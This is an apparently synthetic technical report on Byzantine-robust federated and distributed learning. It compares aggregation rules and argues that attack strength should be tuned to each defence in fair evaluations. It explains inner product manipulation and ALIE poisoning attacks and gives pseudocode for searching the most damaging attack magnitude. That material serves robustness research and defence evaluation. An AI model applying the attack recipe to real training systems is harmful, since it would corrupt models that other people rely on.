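# Tuning Attack Strength to Each Learner in Robustness Experiments, and What Makes a Comparison of Defences Fair

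## Learners, attackers and the size of an attack

Robust machine learning is the study of models and training methods that keep working when someone tampers with them. An attacker may slip bad data or bad updates into the training process, or alter the inputs to a finished model. Researchers test a method by attacking the model themselves during training and reporting its final accuracy. Most attacks have a size, a number the researcher can raise or lower. Anyone comparing several methods has to decide how large an attack each will face, and that decision can change how the methods rank.

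In this report, a *learner* is the entire training algorithm under attack, including its protections. A *defence* is the part of a learner, or of a finished model, meant to limit the harm. The question of attack size comes up in many areas of the field but is easiest to see in distributed training, where many machines train one model together and some of them send bad updates.

### One round of distributed training

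A central server holds the model, and *workers* do the computing. The workers may be processors in one data centre. In federated learning, workers such as phones, hospitals or banks keep their data local and share only the results of computing on it.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe a round of such training in a form that later papers largely keep. At the start of round $t$ the server sends all $n$ workers the current parameters $x_t$, a list of $d$ numbers. Each honest worker $i$ draws a sample of data and computes a vector $g_i$, its estimate of the gradient, which is the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. The estimates differ somewhat from worker to worker, because the samples do. The server merges the $n$ vectors with an *aggregation rule* $F$ and takes a step the opposite way:

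$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma_t \, F(g_1, \dots, g_n)$$

The learning rate $\gamma_t$ sets the length of the step, and then the next round begins. The details vary. In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022), for example, the workers send a running average of their recent gradients, which is less noisy than a single gradient.

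Up to $f$ of the $n$ workers are *Byzantine*, meaning that they can send any vector. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who cannot trust one another's messages. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) list crashes, faulty hardware and unreliable channels as causes of this behaviour, alongside deliberate attack. The usual analysis assumes the worst case, in which one attacker controls all $f$ workers and coordinates them.

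Papers differ in how much they let this attacker see. Blanchard and colleagues give it full knowledge of the aggregation rule and the honest workers' vectors. In Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, the attacker can react to what earlier rounds revealed but cannot read the honest workers' messages. These assumptions are part of the *threat model*, the statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do.

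The obvious aggregation rule is the plain average, and one Byzantine worker is enough to ruin it. Suppose worker $n$ wants the average to come out as some vector $U$. It adds up what the others send and submits

$$g_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} g_i$$

The other workers' contributions cancel, so the average is exactly $U$, for any choice of $U$. Blanchard and colleagues prove the same for every weighted sum with non-zero weights. Choosing different weights therefore helps only if the attacker has already been identified and can be given a weight of zero, in which case no further defence is needed.

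### Four aggregation rules

Four rules recur in the experiments. The *mean* averages the vectors as they come:

$$F(g_1,\dots,g_n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

The *coordinate-wise median* treats each of the $d$ coordinates separately and takes the middle value among the workers:

$$F(g_1,\dots,g_n)_j = \operatorname{median}(g_{1,j}, \dots, g_{n,j})$$

With an even number of workers there are two middle values, and conventions differ; *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026) takes the lower one. The *trimmed mean* also goes coordinate by coordinate. It sorts the $n$ values, drops the $f$ smallest and the $f$ largest, and averages the rest, where $g_{(k),j}$ stands for the $k$-th smallest value in coordinate $j$:

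$$F(g_1,\dots,g_n)_j = \frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{k=f+1}^{n-f} g_{(k),j}$$

*Krum*, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, outputs one worker's vector whole, the one with the smallest summed squared distance to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours:

$$F(g_1,\dots,g_n) = g_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\min_i \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of those neighbours. Their proof needs $2f+2<n$. The sum is restricted to near neighbours because, if it ran over all the other vectors, two colluding workers could get one of their own vectors chosen. One would send an enormous vector to drag the centre of the whole group far away, and the other would send that displaced centre, which lies closest to the group as a whole. The version in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) leaves out the $f$ furthest vectors, while the original leaves out $f+1$, so two papers that both report on "Krum" may have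 used slightly different rules.

A small example compares the four rules. Seven workers, two of them Byzantine, train a model with a single parameter. The honest workers send 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, which average 1.0, and both Byzantine workers send −20. The mean of all seven values is −5, which has the wrong sign. The median is 0.9, the trimmed mean is 0.8, and Krum, using three neighbours, outputs 1.2. All three robust rules are within 0.2 of the honest average.

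Some loss of this sort is unavoidable. A server that always outputs zero is immune to Byzantine workers, as Yin and colleagues remark, and it learns nothing. For a well-behaved class of problems (strongly convex ones) they show that with $N$ data points per worker no algorithm can push the error below the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\left(\frac{f}{n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

up to logarithmic factors. Recruiting more workers shrinks the term $1/\sqrt{n}$ but does nothing for $f/n$ if the bad share stays the same.

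Farhadkhani and colleagues describe the attacker's room in a way that depends only on the vectors themselves. They call a rule resilient if, for every set $S$ of $n-f$ vectors with average $\bar g_S$,

$$\lVert F(g_1,\dots,g_n) - \bar g_S \rVert \le \lambda \max_{i,j \in S} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert$$

The honest workers are one such set, so the output can differ from their average by at most $\lambda$ times the largest disagreement among them. The median, the trimmed mean and a variant of Krum all meet the condition for some $\lambda$ whenever $f<n/2$. No rule can have a $\lambda$ below $f/(n-f)$, which is 0.25 for 5 Byzantine workers among 25. No rule can therefore fully prevent an attacker from moving the output away from the honest average, and the attacker can move it further when honest workers disagree more.

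### Two attacks

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, noticed that a bound on distance is a weaker promise than it seems. Training makes progress only if the aggregate points roughly the same way as the true gradient, that is, if the inner product of the two is not negative. Near the end of training the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise in the workers' estimates does not, so an output that is close to the honest average in distance may still point backwards. Their attack, *inner product manipulation*, aims straight at this. Every Byzantine worker sends

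$$-\varepsilon \, \bar g$$

where $\bar g$ is the average of the honest vectors and $\varepsilon$ is a positive number. The −20 in the example above was this attack with $\varepsilon = 20$.

Against the plain mean the effect is a matter of arithmetic. The aggregate becomes

$$\frac{n-f-\varepsilon f}{n}\,\bar g$$

so the attack merely slows training down as long as $\varepsilon$ is below $n/f-1$, the threshold that *Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) gives, and reverses its direction above that. With 25 workers and 5 of them Byzantine the threshold is 4. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the server takes steps of 78 per cent of the honest length. At $\varepsilon = 10$ it walks backwards, with steps 20 per cent longer than the honest ones. For the other aggregation rules there is no such simple threshold, and the $\varepsilon$ that hurts one may be harmless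 to another.

The attack of Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, goes by the title of their paper, which researchers shorten to ALIE. Earlier attackers had sent vectors far from the honest ones, and the defences were good at throwing such vectors out. Baruch and colleagues hide inside the honest spread instead. For each coordinate $j$ the attacker works out the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the workers' values, and all Byzantine workers send

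$$\mu_j + z\,\sigma_j$$

Later papers usually write a minus sign. The shift is small in any one coordinate, but it has the same sign in all of them and recurs every round. The attacker does not have to see the honest vectors, since it can estimate $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ from the Byzantine workers' own data.

How large can $z$ be? The original rule starts from the majority that an attacker would need in order to control the median. With $f$ workers in hand, the attacker is short by

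$$s = \left\lfloor \frac{n}{2} + 1 \right\rfloor - f$$

If $s$ honest workers happen to lie even further out than the malicious value, on the same side, then the malicious value is the median. So the attacker takes the largest $z$ at which the normal distribution still leaves enough honest workers out there:

$$z_{\max} = \max\left\{ z : \phi(z) < \frac{n-s}{n} \right\}$$

where $\phi$ is the cumulative standard normal function. In the worked example of Baruch and colleagues there are 50 workers, 24 of them Byzantine. Then $s = 2$, the fraction is 0.96, and $z_{\max}$ comes to 1.75.

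Shifts of this size can substantially reduce accuracy. Baruch and colleagues measured the effect by making every worker shift its parameters, with no defence in place. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, the best accuracy fell from 59.6 per cent to 28.4 per cent at $z=0.5$ and to 17.5 per cent at $z=1.5$. On MNIST, an easier set of handwritten digits, it fell from 96.1 per cent to 77.8 per cent at $z=1.5$.

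The seven-worker example shows how attackers can benefit from hiding. The honest values have a standard deviation of about 0.30. With $z=1.5$ and a minus sign, both Byzantine workers send 0.545. The median stays at 0.9 and the trimmed mean is 0.815, hardly different from before. But Krum, which rejected −20 when the same two workers sent it, now outputs 0.545. The two malicious values coincide, so each has a neighbour at distance zero and scores 0.13, lower than the best honest score of 0.16.

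The formula for $z$ has changed since 2019. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) and *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) both credit Baruch and colleagues with a version that replaces $(n-s)/n$ by $(n-f-s)/(n-f)$. This version counts the $s$ stragglers as a share of the honest workers only, which makes more sense because only the honest workers' values follow the distribution. It also gives smaller attacks. With 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, $z$ is about 0.25 under the later version and 0.47 under the 2019 formula, so a paper that says only that it ran ALIE "with the standard $z$" leaves the value uncertain by a factor of nearly two.

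### What the threat model fixes and what it leaves open

The numbers $f$ and $\varepsilon$ both affect how strong an attack is, but they are different kinds of setting, and most of the argument about fair comparisons depends on that difference.

A *budget* is a limit that the threat model sets on the attacker, such as the number of Byzantine workers, $f$. Raising $f$ from 5 to 11 changes the problem, so a learner that fails at 11 can still meet a claim to tolerate 5. Krum and the trimmed mean even use $f$ in their formulas, so a server set up for 5 Byzantine workers is operating outside its specification when 11 attack. A fair comparison of two learners requires the same $f$ for both, since they would otherwise face different problems.

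A *free parameter* is a setting that the attacker may choose freely within the budget. Examples are the $\varepsilon$ of inner product manipulation and the $z$ of ALIE. Byzantine workers may send any vector, so an attacker who moves from $\varepsilon=0.1$ to $\varepsilon=10$ stays within the same budget. When Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2024) probe existing defences in *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both*, they fix the budget at 5 malicious clients out of 25 and try values of the free parameter $z$ from 0.25 to 2.

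The formula that computes $z$ from $n$ and $f$ is only advice to the attacker, though it can make $z$ look like part of the rules. With 25 workers, the later version of the formula raises $z$ from 0.25 to about 1.06 as $f$ goes from 5 to 11. Baruch and colleagues themselves used a $z$ of 1.5 in their MNIST experiment, which had 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, although the 2019 formula gives about 0.6 for those numbers. *FedSECA* (2024) sets the formula aside as ineffective in its setting and uses a value slightly above 1, chosen by its effect on a system with no defence.

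The threat model determines whether a number is a budget or a free parameter. If a threat model capped the length of the vectors that a Byzantine worker may send, the cap would be a budget, and the attacker could choose $\varepsilon$ freely only while the vectors stayed within it. We can call the number that scales an attack of a given form the *attack magnitude*. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) call it the attack factor in *ByzFL*, a software library for such experiments, and write it $\tau$ for both attacks.

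The symbol $\varepsilon$ can mislead readers because its meaning varies between papers. In work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a trained model gets them wrong, $\varepsilon$ usually stands for the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. It limits the attacker, so an experiment that allowed a larger $\varepsilon$ against one defence than against another would be plainly unfair. In inner product manipulation, $\varepsilon$ is a free parameter, so anyone who calls such a difference unfair would need to explain why. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* calls its $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 the "strength of the attack", which could fit either meaning. In the same literature, Farhadkhani and colleagues use $\varepsilon$ for the error that a learner must get below, and Xiang and colleagues use it for how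 much the published model may reveal about any one participant.

Even with equal budgets, researchers disagree about how to set an attack's free parameters in a fair comparison. One view is that the attacker should tune the attack to each learner separately, using the magnitude that harms that learner most. Another is that every learner should face the same attack, run in the same way and at a magnitude fixed beforehand. The third is that the attacker's resources must be equal, such as computing time, the number of attempts and knowledge of the defence.

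## The case for tuning the attack to each learner

To call a learner Byzantine-robust is to claim that it trains well no matter what $f$ of the workers send. One damaging attack within the threat model refutes that claim, and surviving a weak attack does little to support it, so a test should look for the most damaging attack. The argument for tuning is that the magnitude of the most damaging attack differs from learner to learner.

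The formal definitions are just as broad. Yi, You and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning*, collect four definitions of a robust aggregation rule, including the resilience condition of Farhadkhani and colleagues, and each has to hold whatever the Byzantine vectors are. In the definition from *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, for example, a rule is robust if

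$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(g_1,\dots,g_n) - \bar g \rVert^2 \le c\,\delta\,\rho^2$$

where $\bar g$ is the honest average, $\delta$ is the share of Byzantine workers, $\rho^2$ limits the expected squared distance between two honest vectors, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the rule. The budget $\delta$ appears in the formula and the attack magnitude does not. A rule that stayed within the limit against inner product manipulation at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and broke it at $\varepsilon = 10$ would not be robust in this sense.

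### The worst case as a formula

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of attacks that the threat model permits, and $\mathrm{acc}(L,a)$ the accuracy that learner $L$ reaches under attack $a$. The robustness of $L$ is its accuracy under the worst of these attacks:

$$R(L) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathrm{acc}(L,a)$$

The most robust learner is the one that attains

$$\max_{L} \; \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathrm{acc}(L,a)$$

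The minimum is inside the maximum, so we have to find it separately for each learner. This matches the order of events in the usual threat model, where someone deploys a learner and an attacker who knows how it works then decides what to send.

Now take attacks $a_\tau$ of a single form that differ only in their magnitude $\tau$. The most damaging magnitude is

$$\tau^*(L) = \arg\min_{\tau} \, \mathrm{acc}(L, a_\tau)$$

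and it depends on $L$. An experiment that uses one magnitude $\tau_0$ for everybody measures $\mathrm{acc}(L,a_{\tau_0})$, which is never lower than $R(L)$ and may be much higher. If the excess were the same for all learners, the ranking would survive. But it can be zero for one learner and fifty percentage points for another, and then the ranking can come out wrong. Trying several magnitudes and keeping the lowest accuracy reduces the excess, though it removes it only if the search finds the worst attack.

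### A worked example

Larger attacks do not always do more damage, so a tester cannot simply use the largest magnitude available against every learner. A small example shows this. Suppose seven honest workers send −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, which average 1, and four Byzantine workers all send $-s$. Because the honest average is 1, this is inner product manipulation with $\varepsilon = s$. Krum allows at most four Byzantine workers among eleven. The table gives the distance between each rule's output and the honest average.

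| Rule | $s=0.2$ | $s=1.5$ | $s=10$ | Largest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.44 | 0.91 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Krum | 1.2 | 2.5 | at most 0.5 | 2.5 |

The mean's error is $4(1+s)/11$, which grows without limit.

The median of eleven values is the sixth smallest. With four Byzantine values at the bottom, the median is the second smallest honest value, 0, and it stays at 0 however low the attackers make their values. No other choice of four values does more harm, because the median always lies between the second smallest and the second largest honest values, here 0 and 2.

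Krum behaves differently again. Here it scores each value by the sum of squared distances to its five nearest neighbours and outputs the value with the lowest score. The other three Byzantine values are identical to any given one, so only its two nearest honest neighbours add to its score. At $s=1.5$ these are −0.5 and 0, and the score is $1^2 + 1.5^2 = 3.25$. The lowest honest score is 4.25, so Krum outputs −1.5. At $s=10$ the Byzantine score is 190.25 and the lowest honest score is 4.75, so Krum picks an honest value near the middle. Three honest values tie for that score, which is why the error is given as "at most 0.5". Krum switches from the Byzantine value to an honest one at about $s = 1.77$. Just below this, its error is 2.77, the most that any four Byzantine values can cause, and just above it the error is 0.5 or less.

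At $s=0.2$ and $s=1.5$, the mean looks best and Krum worst. At $s=10$, Krum looks best and the mean worst. If we judge each rule by its own largest error, the order from best to worst is median, Krum, mean. No single magnitude gives that order, because Krum does worse than the median only when $s$ is below 1.77, and there the mean does better than Krum.

The same pattern appears in other fields. *A Parametric Framework for the Comparison of Methods of Very Robust Regression* (2014) finds that only outliers at an intermediate distance bias the fitted line appreciably. In sensor networks, a central station combines yes-or-no reports from many sensors, some of them malicious. If the malicious sensors flip every report and the station identifies them, it can flip their reports back and learn from them. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*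 (2025) explains that attackers do better against such a station by flipping each report with probability one half, because those reports carry no information.

### How the median and Krum fail

Xie and colleagues proved that inner product manipulation can turn both the median and Krum backwards, and their proofs point to opposite magnitudes.

For the median they take the worst case that still leaves an honest majority, $n = 2f+1$. Consider one coordinate in which the honest average is positive. The attacker places all $f$ of its values below the smallest honest value. That honest value now has $f$ values below it and $f$ above it, so it is the median. Among $k$ numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$, the smallest always lies at least $\sigma/\sqrt{k-1}$ below their average. The median is therefore negative as soon as the honest average drops below

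$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n-f-1}}$$

With 13 honest workers, the threshold is about $0.29\sigma$. Training eventually reaches it because the gradient shrinks and the noise does not. The attacker only has to get past the smallest honest value, so a large $\varepsilon$ is the safe choice, but going further past that value gains nothing.

The proof for Krum also takes the largest $f$ that the rule allows, $n = 2f+3$. All Byzantine workers send $-\varepsilon \bar g$. Krum then counts $f+1$ neighbours for each vector. A Byzantine vector has $f-1$ twins at distance zero, which leaves two honest neighbours. Xie and colleagues assume that every honest vector lies within a distance $\lVert \bar g \rVert$ of the honest average, so each of these two neighbours is at most $(2+\varepsilon)\lVert \bar g \rVert$ away, and

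$$\text{score of a Byzantine vector} \le 2(2+\varepsilon)^2 \lVert \bar g \rVert^2$$

An honest vector has no twins. It is at least $\varepsilon \lVert \bar g \rVert$ from every Byzantine vector, and if the attacker makes $\varepsilon$ small enough, it is at least that far from every other honest vector too. All its $n-f-2$ neighbours therefore add to its score:

$$\text{score of an honest vector} \ge (n-f-2)\,\varepsilon^2 \lVert \bar g \rVert^2$$

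When there are enough workers, the Byzantine score is lower than the honest workers' scores, so Krum outputs a vector that points the wrong way. A large $\varepsilon$ makes the attack fail because it moves the Byzantine vectors away from their two honest neighbours, which raises the Byzantine score. The honest workers' scores stay low because each has enough honest neighbours that the attackers' vectors don't count towards its score.

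The proof requires many honest workers, more than 20 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and more than 884 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Xie and colleagues point out that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and in their experiments the attack worked with far fewer workers.

In those experiments they trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, started the attack after training had made some progress, and averaged ten runs. Against the median they used 12 Byzantine workers and set $\varepsilon$ to 10, 0.1, 0 and −10. The median failed at both positive values, stopped making progress at 0, and withstood the attack at −10, where the Byzantine vectors point the right way. Against Krum they used 11 Byzantine workers and set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 10. Krum failed at every value except 10.

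The result for Krum supports tuning more strongly than the result for the median. According to the theory, the median is vulnerable to large $\varepsilon$, yet 0.1 was enough to break it, probably because there were so many attackers. When 12 of 25 values are the same Byzantine value, the median equals that value whenever at least one honest value lies on each side of it, so even a tiny $\varepsilon$ moves the model slowly backwards. Testing only at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would therefore have broken both rules, but testing only at $\varepsilon = 10$ would have missed Krum's weakness. Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum in a similar way, against an attacker who sends the opposite of the true gradient, scaled to a great length. Xie and colleagues note that this resembles their own attack with a large $\varepsilon$, which explains why Krum withstood it.

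We cannot use the two experiments to rank the median against Krum, because their budgets differ by one worker. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, compared the rules at equal budgets, with 5 Byzantine workers among 20. They ran inner product manipulation at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 100$, which are below and above the threshold of 3 at which the attack reverses the mean. In one setting, each worker trained on its own share of CIFAR-10 for 50 steps and then sent the change in its model. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, accuracy was 76.2 per cent for the mean, 66.4 per cent for the median and 54.5 per cent for Krum. At $\varepsilon = 100$, the mean fell to 10.0 per cent, which is chance level, while the median reached 65.0 per cent and Krum 72.3 per cent. Ranked by worst result, the order from best to worst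 is median, Krum, mean, as in the worked example, and again neither magnitude alone gives this order.

That does not happen in every setting. When the workers sent single gradients, the worst results were 50.6 per cent for Krum, 33.3 for the median and 10.0 for the mean, and the run at $\varepsilon = 100$ gave the same order on its own. A fixed magnitude can therefore produce the right ranking, but Li and colleagues had to try the other magnitude to know that it did.

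### Sensitivity curves

Statisticians studied the link between the size of an outlier and the harm it does long before anyone trained models on many machines. John Tukey proposed the *sensitivity curve*, which plots how far an estimate moves when one extra observation $z$ joins a sample $Y$. With $N$ observations in all, it is

$$\mathrm{SC}(z) = N\,\bigl(F(Y \cup \{z\}) - F(Y)\bigr)$$

Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir (2023), in *Attacks on Robust Distributed Learning Schemes via Sensitivity Curve Maximization*, extended the definition to several identical outliers, which suits Byzantine workers who all send the same vector. In the worked example, the curve is $-4(1+s)$ for the mean and $-11$ for the median. These values are the errors in the table multiplied by $-11$.

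The curve's *gross-error sensitivity* is its greatest distance from zero, and its *rejection point* is the point beyond which an outlier has no influence. Both are infinite for the mean. The median has a finite gross-error sensitivity but never rejects an outlier completely, so its curve levels off. Both are finite for Multi-Krum, which averages several of the vectors with the lowest Krum scores. Its curve must return to zero, so the most harmful outlier is of moderate size.

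An attacker can read the best magnitude off such a curve. Schroth and colleagues take the smallest value at which the curve is highest and have every Byzantine worker send it. The mean's curve has no peak, so against the mean they use a very large constant. Against the trimmed mean, the attacker sends a value just inside the range that the rule keeps. Talwar's estimator averages the values within about 2.8 units of the centre and drops the rest, so its curve peaks at about 2.8 units. A unit here is a robust measure of the spread. Tukey's biweight gives values less weight the further they lie from the centre, and none beyond 4.685 units. Its curve peaks at $4.685/\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.1 units.

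They then tried the large constant and the three derived attacks on networks of 32 machines that fitted a linear model by exchanging parameters with their neighbours. Each rule usually came last, or did much worse than it did under the other attacks, when it faced the attack made for it. At one level of contamination, for example, the mean came last under the large constant, the trimmed mean under its own attack and Talwar's estimator under its own. The exception was the attack made for the biweight, which hurt Talwar's estimator slightly more than the biweight. In most cases, an experimenter who ran only one of these four attacks would have determined which rule did worst by choosing that attack.

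In a later paper the dependence on the rule is part of the definition. Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir (2024), in *Sensitivity Curve Maximization*, call an attack optimal for a given aggregation rule and a given set of honest vectors if it moves the output as far as possible:

$$Z^* = \arg\max_{Z} \; \mathrm{dist}\bigl(F(Y \cup Z),\, F(Y)\bigr)$$

Here $Z$ stands for the Byzantine vectors. The largest displacement in a single round is only a proxy for damage to the trained model, since pushes in random directions cancel out over many rounds. The paper therefore adds a condition that keeps successive pushes aligned. With this condition, the attack reduced accuracy on MNIST to the level of random guessing for one rule, a coordinate-wise Huber estimator, and did more harm there than either ALIE or a large constant. Against self-centred clipping, however, the large constant did the most harm, and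 the paper leaves finding the best attack on that rule as an open problem.

The defence MixTailor draws its aggregation rule at random in every round so that attackers cannot predict which rule to tune against. Schroth and colleagues show that its sensitivity curve is the average of the curves of the rules it draws from. If one of those rules is the plain mean, the average curve grows without limit, so the mixture is not robust either. An attacker who cannot tune to the rule used in a given round can still tune to the mixture, which is the learner the defender has deployed.

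### Hidden attacks and open ones

Yi and colleagues argue that no aggregation rule does best at every attack magnitude. Such a rule would make the choice of magnitude irrelevant. They distinguish a *sneak attack*, in which the Byzantine vectors lie among the honest ones, from a *siege attack*, in which they lie outside. Their example has eleven vectors in a plane, four of them Byzantine, and the server receives the same arrangement of vectors in both cases.

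The worked example can serve the same purpose. At $s = 0.2$ the server receives −0.5, four copies of −0.2, and then 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. We have assumed that the four workers who sent −0.2 are Byzantine, so this is a sneak attack on an honest average of 1. But the Byzantine workers could equally be the four who sent 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The remaining seven values then average −0.11, and the attack is a siege. The server receives the same eleven numbers in both cases, so each rule gives the same output. The errors, however, are now 0.68 for the mean, 0.11 for the median and 0.09 for Krum, which makes the mean the worst of the three rules when it was previously the best.

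More generally, the plain average of the eleven values, 0.56, lies between the two possible honest averages, −0.11 and 1. Any rule whose output is closer to one of them than the plain average is must therefore be less accurate than the plain average when the other is the true one.

The designer therefore has to trade performance under large outliers against performance under small ones, and a test at one magnitude measures only one side of this trade-off. Most robust rules guard against large outliers, and Yi and colleagues give a good reason: an attacker outside the honest range can do unlimited harm, while the spread of the honest vectors limits the harm from one hidden among them. Testing with only large outliers makes these rules look better than they are, and using only small ones does the same for the mean.

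They trained a classifier of handwritten characters with 35 workers, 14 of them Byzantine, under six attacks. Under inner product manipulation, the plain average kept 79 per cent accuracy, while the median fell to 7 per cent and Krum to 1 per cent. Under the omniscient attack of Blanchard and colleagues, the average fell to 0 per cent, the median to 2 per cent and Krum to 10 per cent. The omniscient attack resembles inner product manipulation at a large magnitude, so the average's lead over Krum depended almost entirely on the length of the vector the Byzantine workers sent.

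Yi and colleagues report each learner's worst result and judge the learners by it. Two of their own do best, at 62 and 61 per cent, while the next best reaches 20 per cent. In both, the server proposes two updated models, one suited to each kind of attack, and the workers vote on them after measuring both on fresh data. These learners avoid the dilemma because the vote adds information that the vectors alone do not contain. But 62 per cent is the lowest result over six preset attacks, so a tuned attack might lower it further.

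### One attacker, different choices

A critic may object that if Krum faces $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and the mean faces $\varepsilon = 100$, the learners no longer face the same attack and the comparison has no common standard. Many researchers hold the attack constant. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026), for example, compares the median with the trimmed mean under the same realisation of each attack.

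Defenders of tuning reply that the learners face the same attacker. In the formula, $\mathcal{A}$ is the same set for every $L$. The attacker controls the same number of workers, knows as much about each learner and may send the same vectors. It could have used $\varepsilon = 0.5$ against the mean and $\varepsilon = 100$ against Krum, but it chose other values to do more harm. The experimenter holds the attacker's aim and options constant, and the magnitude results from applying them to a particular learner.

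Robust statistics has treated comparisons this way for decades. Its model of contamination takes a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the data from a known distribution $P_0$ and the rest from any distribution $G$ at all. (The symbol $\varepsilon$ is a budget here.) The *maximum bias* of an estimator $T$ is the largest bias that any such $G$ can cause:

$$B(T,\varepsilon) = \sup_{G} \; \mathrm{bias}\bigl(T,\; (1-\varepsilon)P_0 + \varepsilon G\bigr)$$

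The supremum is taken separately for each estimator, and the $G$ that is worst for one may not be worst for another. Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, credit Peter Huber's 1964 paper with the best-known result of this kind, that the median has the smallest maximum bias among estimators of a distribution's centre that shift along with the data. This result compares estimators at the same $\varepsilon$, each under its own worst contamination.

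A shared magnitude is also less neutral than it looks, because the same value can affect learners differently and someone has to choose it. Suppose a learner shortens every vector longer than some limit before averaging. If $-\varepsilon\bar g$ is already longer than the limit at $\varepsilon = 10$, then $\varepsilon = 100$ is the same attack on this learner but a very different one on the plain mean. In the worked example, choosing $s = 0.2$ favours the mean and choosing $s = 10$ favours Krum.

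Fixing the magnitude also makes the attacker move first. If the server could pick its rule after learning which of the three values of $s$ the attacker had chosen, it could keep its error to at most 0.91 by using the mean against 0.2 and 1.5 and Krum against 10. But an operator who deploys a learner has to choose the rule before the attacker chooses $s$. The lowest error the operator can then guarantee is 1.0, and only by choosing the median, which is not the best rule in any column of the table.

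The argument for tuning holds when the claim is that a learner withstands every attack within the threat model, but it has less force for other claims. Someone who expects crashes and faulty hardware may care more about typical damage than the worst case, and might reasonably prefer the mean to Krum if large outliers are very rare. An attacker who cannot find out which learner is in use cannot tune the attack to that learner, and the test should reflect this. A tuned comparison also depends on a thorough search, because a learner will look more robust than it is if the experimenter never tries the attack magnitude that harms it most.

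## How the attack magnitude is searched for

Most searches for the worst magnitude follow one recipe. The experimenter fixes the direction of the attack, lists some candidate magnitudes, computes how the learner would respond to each, and keeps the one that does the most damage. In distributed training the response is cheap to compute, because the aggregation rule is a formula and an experimenter who simulates all the workers already has the honest vectors. The attacker can therefore rehearse a round before sending anything:

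```
in every round:
    m = average of the honest vectors
    p = direction of the attack
    for each candidate magnitude τ:
        b = m + τ p
        r = F(honest vectors, f copies of b)
        damage[τ] = distance between r and m
    τ* = the candidate with the largest damage
    all f Byzantine workers send m + τ* p
```

Inner product manipulation is the case $p = -m$. The malicious vector is then $(1-\tau)m$, so $\tau = 1 + \varepsilon$ in the notation of the earlier sections. For ALIE, $p$ is the negative of the coordinate-wise standard deviations and $\tau$ is $z$. In the worked example with eleven values, the candidates were $s = 0.2$, 1.5 and 10. The procedure selects 10 against the mean and 1.5 against Krum, while all three tie against the median.

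An "optimised" attack can mean different things in different papers. The attacker may set one magnitude for the whole run or a new one in every round. It may know the aggregation rule or have to guess it. The search may maximise the harm that the paper reports, or a quantity that is easier to compute. Each choice affects how useful a tuned result is.

### Searching for one coefficient

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, reached the recipe by simplifying a harder problem. Write $F_{\gamma,p}$ for the output of the aggregation rule when every Byzantine worker sends $\bar g + \gamma p$. Ideally the attacker would solve

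$$\max_{\gamma,\,p} \; \lVert F_{\gamma,p} - \bar g \rVert$$

over all directions $p$ and coefficients $\gamma$. Robust rules sort, trim and select, so their output is generally not a differentiable function of what the workers send, and the usual gradient methods do not work well. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr therefore fix $p$ and search for $\gamma$ alone.

Against the trimmed mean they keep this objective as it stands. Against Krum they use a constraint:

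$$\max \gamma \quad \text{such that} \quad F_{\gamma,p} = \bar g + \gamma p$$

The attacker wants the largest $\gamma$ at which Krum still outputs the malicious vector. The damage is then $\gamma \lVert p \rVert$.

The algorithm adjusts $\gamma$ step by step instead of trying a grid of values. It starts with a large $\gamma$ and checks whether the attack succeeds, which for Krum means that the rule would output the malicious vector. It lowers $\gamma$ if the attack fails, and if the attack succeeds, it records the value and tries a larger one. Each step is half as long as the one before, and the search stops when the current $\gamma$ is close enough to the last recorded value.

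In the worked example, the malicious value is $1-\gamma$, and the largest $\gamma$ that Krum accepts is about 2.77. The search starts at 5. Krum rejects 5, 3.75, 3.13 and 2.81, then accepts 2.66, and the search converges to about 2.77. An earlier attack on Krum by Fang and colleagues halves $\gamma$ until Krum accepts the vector. From the same start, it would stop at 2.5 and do about a tenth less damage.

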